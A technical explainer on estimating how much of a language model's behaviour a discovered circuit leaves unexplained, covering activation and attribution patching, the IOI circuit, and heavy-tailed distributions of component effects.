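# Estimating how much of a behaviour a discovered circuit leaves unexplained when component effects are heavy-tailed

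## Circuits, component effects and three meanings of "unexplained"

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers who apply it to language models often look for a circuit, a small subset of the parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any sparse set of parts and connections that is enough by itself to restore much of the model's performance on a task.

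A circuit is a sparse set of a model's components that explains much of a behaviour, but not all of it. The best-known circuit in a language model includes about 1% of the places where its discoverers could have looked. Anyone who wants to use such a circuit to predict or change the model's behaviour needs some idea of how much of that behaviour could still depend on the other 99%. "How much" can refer to several different quantities, and distinguishing them takes a little formal setup.

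### A transformer as a graph of components

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Attention heads read from the stream and carry information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP blocks, each a layer of many neurons, transform the vector at a single position. Both kinds of unit add their results to the stream, so the output of any unit can reach any unit in a later layer. It is therefore natural to represent the model as a directed graph, with the units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit's output enters another's input.

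A component is any part of this graph that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, a neuron, a learned feature (a direction in the network's activity identified by an auxiliary network) or an edge between two of these. The number of components therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. The two- to four-billion-parameter models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 to 1,188 components if the units are heads and whole MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 if the units are neurons. Many studies also count a head at each token position as a separate component, which multiplies the count by the length of the prompt.

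### The effect of one component

The standard way to find out what a component contributes is ablation, in the broad sense of replacing the component's activation (the value it computes on a given prompt) and seeing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's value on a different prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's usual average as a constant, and used averages instead. Many later papers use the third option, called activation patching.

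Their study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, is a good running example. They examined a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "While Anna and Tom were working at the office, Tom gave a book to", and should continue with "Anna". This unfinished sentence is the clean prompt. A reference prompt keeps the grammar but removes the information the task needs, for example by using three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. The two together make a prompt pair.

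The experiment also needs a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The effect of a component n on one prompt pair is then, in the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, slightly simplified:

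I(n; x, r) = L(M(x with n set to n(r))) − L(M(x))

Here M is the model, x the clean prompt, r the reference prompt, n(r) the component's activation on the reference prompt, and L the behaviour measure. To compute the effect, one runs the model on r and stores n's activation, runs it on x, runs it on x again with the stored activation replacing n's own, and subtracts the second run's L from the third's. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the second run and 2.3 in the third, the effect is −1.2, and the component supported the behaviour. A positive effect means that the component suppressed it. Averaging over many prompt pairs gives the component's average effect, I(n).

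The sign of a component's effect can be dropped before or after averaging over prompts, and the results can differ greatly. If replacing a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the absolute value of its average effect is 0, but the average of its absolute effects is 2. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as |I(n)|, the absolute value of the average, and "absolute effect" has that sense here. When they estimate contributions, however, they take absolute values before averaging, because they found that positive and negative effects often cancel across IOI prompts. The average of absolute values is always at least as large as |I(n)|, so an upper limit on it also applies to |I(n)|. An upper limit on |I(n)| alone still allows large effects on individual prompts. In a few instances, they saw components that mattered only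 when one particular name appeared, and averaging over all names makes such a component look negligible.

### What an effect depends on

A component's measured effect depends on the prompt pairs and the measure used. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the role of the prompts with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between these two prompts finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Parts that detect that the text is English, or that it states a fact, do the same thing on both prompts, so swapping their activations changes nothing and they score zero, even though the model may need them.

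The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Writing reference activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component, while writing clean activations into the reference run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. The formula above uses the first direction.

The apparent size of a component's effect also depends on the measure. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear reading of that stream, so a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. But according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log probability, the other common measure, stops changing once the correct answer is already clearly the most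 likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found that probability put far more weight on the last token of the subject than logit difference did, with a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22 in one of two set-ups. So if a handful of components seem to have much larger effects than the rest, part of the gap may come from the measure, which complicates any argument that rests on how large the largest effects are.

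### Why most components go unmeasured

Measuring exact effects takes one model run per component per prompt pair. This is trivial for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per position. At a hypothetical and generous rate of a thousand runs a second, one prompt pair would take a month. The 120 pairs they built for a small version of IOI would take ten years at that prompt length.

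The usual way round this is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation. The idea is to treat the model as locally linear. The gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to a component's activation gives the rate at which the measure changes as that activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two stored activations gives an estimate of the effect:

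estimated I(n; x, r) = (n(r) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all components at once, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens. Testing each of the 1,200 heads separately at each of the 100 positions would take 120,000 runs, while this method takes about as much computation as four.

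Attribution patching makes errors, and Nanda noted that for a method meant to narrow the search, false negatives (components with a large true effect but a low rank) matter much more than false positives. An exact measurement exposes a component that was overrated, but an underrated one lands far down the list, where nobody checks.

In most circuit discovery, the researcher ranks components by exact or approximate effect, keeps those at the top, and tests whether they reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Li and Subramani keep a fixed share of the components, anywhere from the top 1% to the top 30%. Other methods start with the full graph and delete the connections with the smallest effects. *Representations in Motion* (2026) shows why keeping only the top components is appealing. Patching heads one at a time showed that most had little or no effect on the answer and a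 few in the middle layers had a large one. Patching just a handful of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the behavioural effect, while patching an equal number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

Which components fall outside the circuit is less settled than the recipe suggests, because one extraction run may leave out a component that another includes. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task. Even repeated extractions under the same conditions produced circuits with different connections that carried out the same computation. Of the components outside a given circuit, the researcher has measured some exactly and found their effects small, but has at most an estimate for the rest. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from this second group, the unexamined components.

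### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for the heads that feed those, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Attach to each token a record of the token before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has already occurred and signal where |
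| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and push its logit down |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Do little normally; copy the name if the Name Movers are ablated |

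In the example sentence, the early heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice and the S-Inhibition heads pass this on, so the Name Movers attend to "Anna". Ablating a Negative Name Mover improves the model's score, so a circuit that omitted both of these heads could score higher than the full model. The Backup Name Movers have small effects while the main Name Movers are intact, and Wang and colleagues found them only because they ablated all three Name Movers at once and the behaviour persisted.

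Run on its own, the circuit keeps most of the logit difference, which for several years made it the standard example of a successful explanation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 26,000 prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit gave the model's wrong answer on only 14.2% of those 225. They searched 3,574 omitted combinations of head and position and restored 63, which raised the figure to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the prompts that the model gets right by less than half a percentage point.

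The omitted heads therefore had a systematic effect. The original search relied on an average over all prompts, and a component that matters on fewer than 1% of them hardly changes that average. In 2022, it would have been fair to say that the circuit left little of the average logit difference on IOI unexplained, but wrong to say the same of the errors.

### Largest, total and joint missed effect

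"How much is unexplained" can mean three things, even when the prompts and the measure are fixed. U denotes the set of components outside the circuit.

- The largest missed effect is the biggest |I(n)| of any single component in U.
- The total missed effect is the sum of |I(n)| over all components in U, each measured alone.
- The joint missed effect is I(U), the change in the behaviour when all the components in U are ablated together.

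Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0 on some task, and a circuit leaves out just four components, A to D. The table gives four invented cases. Columns A to D show the effect of ablating each component alone.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Largest | Total | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant component | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Evenly spread | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
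| Opposed | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Interchangeable | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3.0 |

The first three rows assume additivity, meaning that ablating several components together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. The first two rows have the same total and the same joint effect, but in one a single overlooked component carries half the behaviour, while in the other no component carries more than an eighth. In the opposed case, the circuit alone would reproduce the model's logit difference exactly, even though the four missing components have the largest total in the table.

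Additivity fails in the last row. All four components carry the same signal and one copy is enough for the later layers, so removing any one component barely changes the behaviour, but removing all four eliminates three quarters of it. This is the largest joint effect of the four cases, yet someone who measured each component separately would rank the case as the most harmless, even if the measurements were exact and had no false negatives.

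This happens in real networks. In Wang and colleagues' early tests, GPT-2 small still did well at IOI after they ablated any single MLP block other than the first, but failed when they ablated all the blocks after the first together. They kept every MLP block running in their main experiments, so for the IOI circuit "everything outside" means only the other attention heads. The joint effect of a circuit's complement always depends on what the researchers count as a component.

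The total is always at least as large as the largest effect and at most the largest effect times the number of components in U. This upper bound is informative when U has few components, but with 2.7 billion neuron nodes, a guarantee that none has an effect above 0.001 logits still permits a total of 2.7 million logits, which is too large to be informative. If effects are additive, the joint effect cannot exceed the total in size, but without additivity neither the total nor the largest effect limits the joint effect.

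Researchers measure the joint effect most often, since it takes a single altered run per prompt pair. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define a careful version of it, the average unexplained effect. They replace everything that is unimportant under a hypothesis, then average the absolute difference between the altered and original outputs over prompts. Because they take absolute values before averaging, an increase on one prompt cannot cancel a decrease on another, as it can when one compares only the two models' average losses. They also point out that the average can stay small while the difference on some inputs is very large, and that the maximum over inputs may be a better measure for rare failures.

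Which of the three matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to replace the model with its circuit needs the joint effect. Someone deciding whether to keep searching can use the total as a rough guide to how much is left to find. A safety reviewer who worries that one overlooked component can switch a behaviour on or off needs the largest missed effect, which is also the hardest to estimate by measuring a few more components. If effects are heavy-tailed, so that a few components have far larger effects than the rest, finding a thousand small effects does not rule out an enormous one among the components nobody has measured.

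A researcher has a circuit, exact effects for the components near the top of a ranking, estimates of varying quality for the others, and one or two scores for the whole circuit, and must infer from these what the circuit misses. It is an open question how far the scores constrain the largest, total and joint missed effects when a few components may dominate. Random tests of the unexamined components, or a curve fitted to the effects already measured, might put an upper limit on what is missing. That limit would have to be tight enough, and its assumptions reliable enough, to support a claim that a model has no hidden route to a dangerous behaviour.

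## What a heavy tail is and what it implies for the part left over

So far, "heavy-tailed" has meant only that a few components have far larger effects than the rest. Several quite different distributions fit that description, and they have different implications for what a circuit search misses. This section uses the absolute effect of each component measured alone. Its calculations therefore apply to the largest missed effect and the total of the missed effects, but they apply to the joint effect of the missed components only if effects are additive.

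### Heavy tails and the tail index

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) that a value exceeds x, for large x. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook, take the exponential distribution as the dividing line. Its tail falls as e^(−μx) for some rate μ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential, however slow:

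for every μ > 0, the ratio P(X > x) / e^(−μx) has no upper limit as x grows

The normal distribution is light-tailed by this definition, and so is the exponential itself. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, an exact power law:

P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−α), for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index, with a smaller α giving a heavier tail. With α = 2, doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 4, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, going from 1 to 2 divides the chance by 2.7, but going from 10 to 20 divides it by about 22,000. Someone who has seen an effect of 10 therefore has reason to consider an effect of 20 under the power law, but can almost ignore that possibility under the exponential.

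Real data seldom follow a Pareto law across their whole range, so the usual assumption is a weaker condition called regular variation. It requires only that P(X > tx) / P(X > x) approach t^(−α) as x grows. The far tail then behaves like a power law, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution.

Papers define the exponent of a heavy tail differently, so published values are not always directly comparable. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index, so an α of 2.5 there means a tail index of 1.5. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) uses a shape parameter γ, which for power-law tails is the reciprocal of the tail index.

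The term "heavy tail" describes either the shape of the sorted effects over the range they cover, or a distribution from which we imagine the effects were randomly drawn. Strictly speaking, a finite set of effects cannot have a heavy tail, because it has a largest member. Calculations on the sorted effects don't require any randomness, but most theorems about sums and maxima assume independent draws. The components of a trained network are not independent draws, so these theorems are only a guide to what can happen.

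### Sparse, skewed and log-normal effects

A set of effects is sparse if most of them are zero or nearly so. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, model sparsity as a lump of probability at exactly zero, and set that case aside before they study tails. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 components have no effect and the other 100 have effects between 0.9 and 1.1. The top 1% then accounts for the entire total, but the tail is not heavy. Overlooking one of the 100 would miss only about 1% of the total, because none is much larger than the rest. If the 100 effects were instead drawn from a Pareto law with α = 0.5, overlooking one could miss more than half. A histogram of all 10,000 would show the same spike at zero in both cases. *Representations in Motion* reports that most heads have little or no effect and a few have a large one, which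 is good evidence of sparsity but does not establish the shape of the tail.

Skewness is even weaker evidence of a heavy tail, since the exponential distribution is skewed to the right but light-tailed. Newman lists some very skewed quantities that do not follow power laws, including the sizes of American wildfires, which span six orders of magnitude and may follow a power law with an exponential cutoff. Such a distribution is light-tailed by the strict definition, but data from below the cutoff would not reveal this. Component effects presumably have a cutoff too, since a single head can change the logits by only a limited amount. A search therefore depends on whether that cutoff falls below or above the size at which an effect becomes a concern.

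The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution, is heavy-tailed by the textbook definition. But its tail eventually falls faster than any power of x, so it has no finite tail index, and its mean and variance are always finite. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, found that it acts like a normal distribution when σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is low and like a power law when σ is high. The top 1% of values hold 3.4% of the total at σ = 0.5, 9.2% at σ = 1 and 75% at σ = 3.

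### What the top 100 of 10,000 components leave behind

A rank-size curve shows the effects sorted from largest to smallest. If N effects follow a Pareto law, about N · P(X > x) of them exceed x. Setting that number equal to a rank r and solving for x gives the approximate size of the r-th largest effect:

r-th largest effect ≈ m · (N / r)^(1/α)

Effects therefore fall as rank to the power −1/α. A plot of effect against rank on logarithmic axes is a straight line, and a heavier tail makes it steeper.

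Suppose 10,000 components have effects that follow such a curve exactly, scaled so that the largest is 1, and a search finds the largest 100. For α = 1, the effects are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. All 10,000 add up to 9.79 and the first 100 to 5.19, so 4.60 remains, which is 47% of the total. The following table gives the same sums for two other curves. Its last column shows what remains if the search misses the largest component and takes the 101st instead.

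| Effects fall as | Tail index α | Share of the largest component | Left over after the true top 100 | Left over after one mistake at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank^(−2) | 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.6% | 61.4% |
| rank^(−1) | 1 | 10.2% | 47.0% | 57.1% |
| rank^(−1/2) | 2 | 0.5% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

If the search found the top 100 components, a heavier tail makes both the total missed effect and the largest missed effect smaller. The 101st component has about a tenth of the largest component's effect at α = 2, a hundredth at α = 1 and a ten-thousandth at α = 0.5.

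The heavier the tail, the more the left-over share grows when a circuit misses one of the largest components. At α = 0.5, missing the largest component raises that share about a hundredfold, while at α = 2 the same error is barely noticeable. Almost all of this risk comes from the first few ranks. At α = 0.5, missing the tenth-largest component instead would add only 0.6 percentage points. A researcher who expects a very heavy tail should therefore worry less about how many components the circuit includes and more about whether the ranking could have misplaced one of the very largest.

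For α below 1, there is even a guarantee of sorts. Gribonval and colleagues give a standard bound, which in the present notation reads as follows. If the r-th largest effect is never more than R · r^(−1/α), then everything after rank k adds up to at most

R · α/(1 − α) · k^(1 − 1/α)

With R = 1, α = 0.5 and k = 100, the limit is 0.01, and the actual remainder in the example is 0.0099. The bound holds for any number of components, but its premise must hold at every rank, including the ranks of components that nobody has measured. A circuit researcher who knew that the premise held would already know most of what the bound provides.

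The number of components matters more as α rises. Gribonval and colleagues prove that when the distribution's mean is infinite, which for a Pareto law means α ≤ 1, the share left over after removing any fixed top fraction shrinks to zero as the number of components grows. At α = 1, it shrinks very slowly. Removing the top 1% leaves 47% of the total with 10,000 components, 32% with a million, and 21% with the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla 70B. Above α = 1, the left-over share settles at a fixed positive value as the number of components grows.

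### Heavy-tailed but not concentrated

Newman shows that when the tail index α is above 1, the top fraction p holds a share p^((α−1)/α) of the total. With α = 2, the top 1% holds 10%, close to the 9.4% in the finite example. With α = 3, it holds 4.6%.

In an exponential distribution, the top fraction p holds a share p · (1 + ln(1/p)) of the total, which follows from a calculation by Gribonval and colleagues. The top 1% therefore holds 5.6%, which is more than it holds under any Pareto law with α above about 2.7, even though the exponential has the lighter tail.

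The reason is that a Pareto distribution has no values near zero. At α = 3, its smallest value is two thirds of its mean, so most effects are of similar size, and an effect needs to be only 3.1 times the mean to be in the top 1%, compared with 4.6 times under the exponential. The Pareto distribution gives a higher chance of exceeding a given value only when that value is more than about seven times the mean, and too few components are that large to affect the top 1%'s share much. But among 10,000 independent draws, the chance that at least one exceeds 20 times the mean is about 31% for the Pareto distribution and about 1 in 50,000 for the exponential.

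Concentration is therefore a poor test for a heavy tail, because light-tailed effects can be more concentrated than heavy-tailed ones. For exponential effects, which are light-tailed, the largest 32% of components hold 68% of the total. For a Pareto law with α = 3, which is heavy-tailed, it takes the largest 43% to hold 57%. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (Hippeläinen, 2026) shows that under mild conditions some rule of the form "a fraction p of the inputs yields 1 − p of the output" always holds, so finding such a rule is not evidence of a heavy tail. Nair and colleagues likewise warn that the 80/20 pattern and infinite variance, which people often associate with heavy tails, hold only for some heavy-tailed distributions.

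### Infinite means in a finite network

A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if α is above 1, and a finite variance only if α is above 2. A network has a fixed number of components, each with a finite effect, so the sum of their effects is always finite. Newman discusses the same puzzle for solar flares, whose fitted distribution has no finite mean even though the average of the recorded flares can be calculated. When the mean is infinite, the average varies enormously from one sample to the next, so the average of one sample is an unreliable guide to that of another.

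For a circuit researcher, the unstable averages are those over random samples of components. Suppose someone measures 100 of the 10,000 components at random and multiplies the sum of their effects by 100 to estimate the total. On the α = 0.5 curve, the ten largest effects make up 94% of the total, and the sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The estimate then averages about 6% of the true total. The sample also has a 1% chance of containing the largest component, in which case the estimate is more than 60 times the true total. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but the researcher has only one sample. On the α = 2 curve, the same procedure is typically off by about 12%.

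A finite variance does not guarantee quick convergence either. Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to make an average as stable as that of 30 draws from a normal distribution. For a Pareto law with α = 3, which has a finite variance, it takes 543 observations. At α ≈ 1.14, which Taleb associates with the 80/20 rule, it takes more than a billion times as many as for the normal distribution. These figures assume an unlimited supply of independent draws. A network has a finite number of components, so slow convergence is a practical problem only when there are too many to measure them all.

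It can also be hard to tell which side of these boundaries a data set is on. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, fitted power laws to the number of connections per node in 3,440 data sets. In about 10% of them, the estimate of α could be above or below 2 depending only on how many of the values tied at the cutoff were included in the fit.

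### The largest effect compared with the sum

When α is below 1, the largest effect accounts for a substantial share of the sum however many components there are. Let M be the largest of N independent draws from a distribution with a power-law tail and S their sum. For any fraction t between 0 and 1, a draw is t^(−α) times as likely to exceed tM as to exceed M. The number of draws one would expect above M, N · P(X > M), averages about 1 over repetitions, so the expected number of other draws between tM and M is about t^(−α) − 1. It follows that the expected number with sizes between tM and (t + dt)M is α · t^(−α−1) dt. Each of these contributes t to the ratio S/M, so together the other draws contribute

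∫₀¹ t · α · t^(−α−1) dt = α / (1 − α)

The largest draw contributes 1, which gives the limit for large N:

expected value of S/M → 1 + α/(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α)

Bingham and Teugels proved this in 1981, and Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, restates their result with several related ones. The sum is on average twice the largest effect at α = 0.5 and ten times the largest at α = 0.9. For the smooth curve in the earlier example, the sum was only 1.64 times the largest effect at α = 0.5, because the curve fixes the second-largest effect at a quarter of the largest, while in random draws it is on average a third.

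At α = 1, the integral diverges, because the many small draws together begin to outweigh the largest. When the mean is finite, the sum grows in proportion to N while the largest draw typically grows only as N^(1/α), so the largest draw's share shrinks toward zero. Below α = 1, both grow as N^(1/α), but the share still varies from sample to sample however large N becomes, so two networks with the same tail index could differ a good deal in how much of the total their top component accounts for. Nguyen also proves that the largest draw's expected share of the sum rises steadily as α falls.

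The limit can be used to estimate the part left over only if the largest effect found is the largest there is. If α is 0.5 and the largest effect found is 1 logit, the expected total is 2 logits, so everything else adds up to about 1. If the search missed an effect of 30 logits, this calculation would still put the part left over at about 1 logit, which is far too low.

A related result concerns the case in which the missed total turns out to be large. For the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, including the log-normal, the chance that a sum of n independent draws exceeds a very high level x is nearly the same as the chance that a single one of them does:

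P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x), for large x

The statistician Cook, reviewing a monograph on heavy-tailed distributions, explains that when a sum of independent heavy-tailed draws is large, the most likely cause is a single large term. With a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, an unusually large sum would more likely come from many draws that are all somewhat larger than usual. So if effects are heavy-tailed and a circuit has left out far more than expected, the most likely explanation is one overlooked component. This reasoning assumes that the effects are independent. Components that carry copies of the same signal tend to have large or small effects together, so a large missed total could come from several of them at once.

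## How component effects are distributed in measured models

Finding out whether component effects in real networks are heavy-tailed would require measuring the exact effect of every component on one behaviour and then testing the shape of the tail. Researchers have so far done only parts of this. Some measured every component but published only plots or a few summary numbers, some estimated the effects from gradients, and one counted connections between components instead of measuring a behaviour.

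### Effects measured one component at a time

To check the rankings that attribution patching gives, Kramár and colleagues measured true effects by activation patching in four open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied neurons and attention heads separately, split each head into its query, key, value and output, and counted each neuron or head part as a separate component at every token position. Their metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token. Some experiments used a single prompt pair, such as one that swaps Barcelona and Spain for Beijing and China, and others used 100 or 120 pairs.

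They published the distributions of true effects as plots, without a fitted curve. The axis of one plot covers seven powers of ten. A range that wide does not by itself show a heavy tail, because much of it can come from the smallest effects. Among 10,000 draws from the light-tailed exponential distribution, the largest is typically about ten times the mean and the smallest about a ten-thousandth of it, so the largest is about 100,000 times the smallest.

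Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied how instructions such as "do not mention sheep" can make the forbidden word more likely. They disabled each attention head in Llama 3 8B Instruct in turn, just over 1,000 in all, and recorded the change in the model's tendency to produce that word. Most heads had an effect near zero, while a few had effects of up to 4 logits in either direction. According to their summary, 15 to 20 heads typically account for at least 80% of the total effect.

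They also report that 26.7% of heads promote the forbidden word, 29.7% suppress it and 43.7% are neutral. So well over 500 heads have some effect. This is consistent with the rest of their description only if nearly all of those effects are small.

These figures are good evidence of concentration, but several different distributions would produce them. Suppose 20 of 1,024 heads account for 80% of the sum of absolute effects. A power-law rank-size curve with a tail index of about 0.7 gives that share, and so does a log-normal curve with σ slightly above 3. Twenty equally strong heads, with the other 1,004 sharing the remaining 20%, would also give it, but without a heavy tail. Telling these cases apart requires the individual sizes of the top 20 effects.

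### Gradient estimates

Measuring every component exactly is rarely practical when the components are learned features, so most figures for their effects are estimates. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) looked for the features behind demographic stereotypes in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. To estimate a feature's effect, they averaged the gradient at several points between the feature's actual activation and zero.

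In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75–85% of the total absolute attribution (the sum of the absolute values of the estimated effects). The next 100 typically added only 5 to 10 percentage points, so the average feature in the second hundred had roughly a tenth of the estimated effect of the average feature in the first. In layer 0, the top 100 accounted for only about 30%.

Some of this concentration follows from the design of the autoencoder. A feature that is inactive on a prompt has an estimated effect of exactly zero, and most features are inactive on any given prompt. Kramár and colleagues cite successful autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token position for a layer of 500 neurons. A high share for the top 100 may therefore reflect how few features were active, and it does not show how unequal the effects of the active features were.

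Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report apparent evidence against a power law in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They studied how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B chooses between short-term and long-term options, and estimated effects with a similar gradient method. The vast majority of scores were near zero, and they describe the distribution as neither a power law nor an exponential.

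They base this on a histogram with a logarithmic scale for the counts only, and report no formal test. On such a plot an exponential distribution appears as a straight line, so a clear bend is evidence against one. A power law would appear straight only if both scales were logarithmic. A mass of scores near zero can rule out a power law for the whole distribution, but not for the tail.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the circuit "highly diffuse" because no component had a large share of the total effect. They put the top component's share below about 1% in one place and below 0.1% in another. But a diffuse circuit can still have a heavy tail, because a small share of the total can be many times the average. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 230,000 to 350,000 neurons, so a neuron with a 0.05% share would have 115 to 175 times the average effect. If the effects were exponentially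 distributed, the largest would typically be about 13 times the average.

### Every active feature in one layer of Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, traced every active feature in layer 5 of Geneformer, rather than a sample. Geneformer is an 18-layer transformer that takes genes as tokens and was trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. A sparse autoencoder gives each layer 4,608 features, with 32 active at any one position. In layer 5, 4,065 features were active often enough to study.

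For each of these features, Kendiukhov set the activation to zero and ran the rest of the model on 20 cells of the human cell line K562. Kendiukhov then compared the features of layers 6, 11 and 17 with their values in the unaltered run, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A pair of features counted as connected by an edge if |d| exceeded 0.5 and a consistency score exceeded 0.7. Computing the unaltered runs once and storing them kept the experiment to 17.7 hours on a laptop.

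The study found 1,393,850 edges, 27 times as many as an earlier study found by tracing only 30 selected features. Half of the edges led to layer 6 and 18% to layer 17. Features had a mean of 343 edges and a median of 284. Eight features had none, 72 (1.8%) had more than 1,000, and the most connected had 2,138.

Kendiukhov calls this distribution heavy-tailed and likens it to scale-free networks, whose connection counts follow a power law. The published numbers do not support that label. They fall below what an exponential distribution with the same mean would give on every measure that bears on the tail:

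| | Geneformer layer 5 | Exponential with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Features with more than 500 edges | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| Features with more than 1,000 edges | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Most edges of any feature | 2,138 | about 3,050 |
| Share of all edges held by the top 20 features | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The 72 features with more than 1,000 edges account for only 6–7% of all edges. The edge counts are skewed, with some features much better connected than others, but their tail is lighter than exponential. A feature could have up to 13,824 edges, the number of features in the three later layers, so this limit does not explain the light tail.

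However, an edge count records only how many later features respond to an ablation by more than a threshold, not how strongly they respond or how much the behaviour changes. A feature with one enormous effect therefore has a far lower count than a feature with 1,000 effects just over the threshold. Many edges may also carry duplicate information, since Kendiukhov found that ablating related features together had less effect than the sum of the separate ablations. The tracing found light-tailed counts but did not measure Geneformer's output, and effects on the output could be heavy-tailed or light-tailed whatever the distribution of the counts.

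### Differences between tasks and architectures

Most well-known circuits come from simple tasks such as IOI, and harder tasks may involve more of the network. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal Head Gating*, using four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjusted all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task. They then continued the fit twice, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. If a gate stays open under pressure to close, its head helps with the task.

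By this test, 52.6% of heads helped with mathematics problems, 27.4% with common-sense questions and 25.6% with syntax. The sets of helpful heads were also more stable for mathematics. Depending on the model, 18–38% of heads helped in all ten repetitions of the fit, compared with at most 1.5% for syntax.

A gate score cannot exceed 1, so it cannot show whether one head matters a hundred times as much as another. It measures sparsity, or how many heads a task uses. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rank-size curve from a simple task also holds for multi-step reasoning.

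Architecture seems to matter as well. In standard attention, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies from there. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads share one set. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to ablate, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of performance on each task.

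| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
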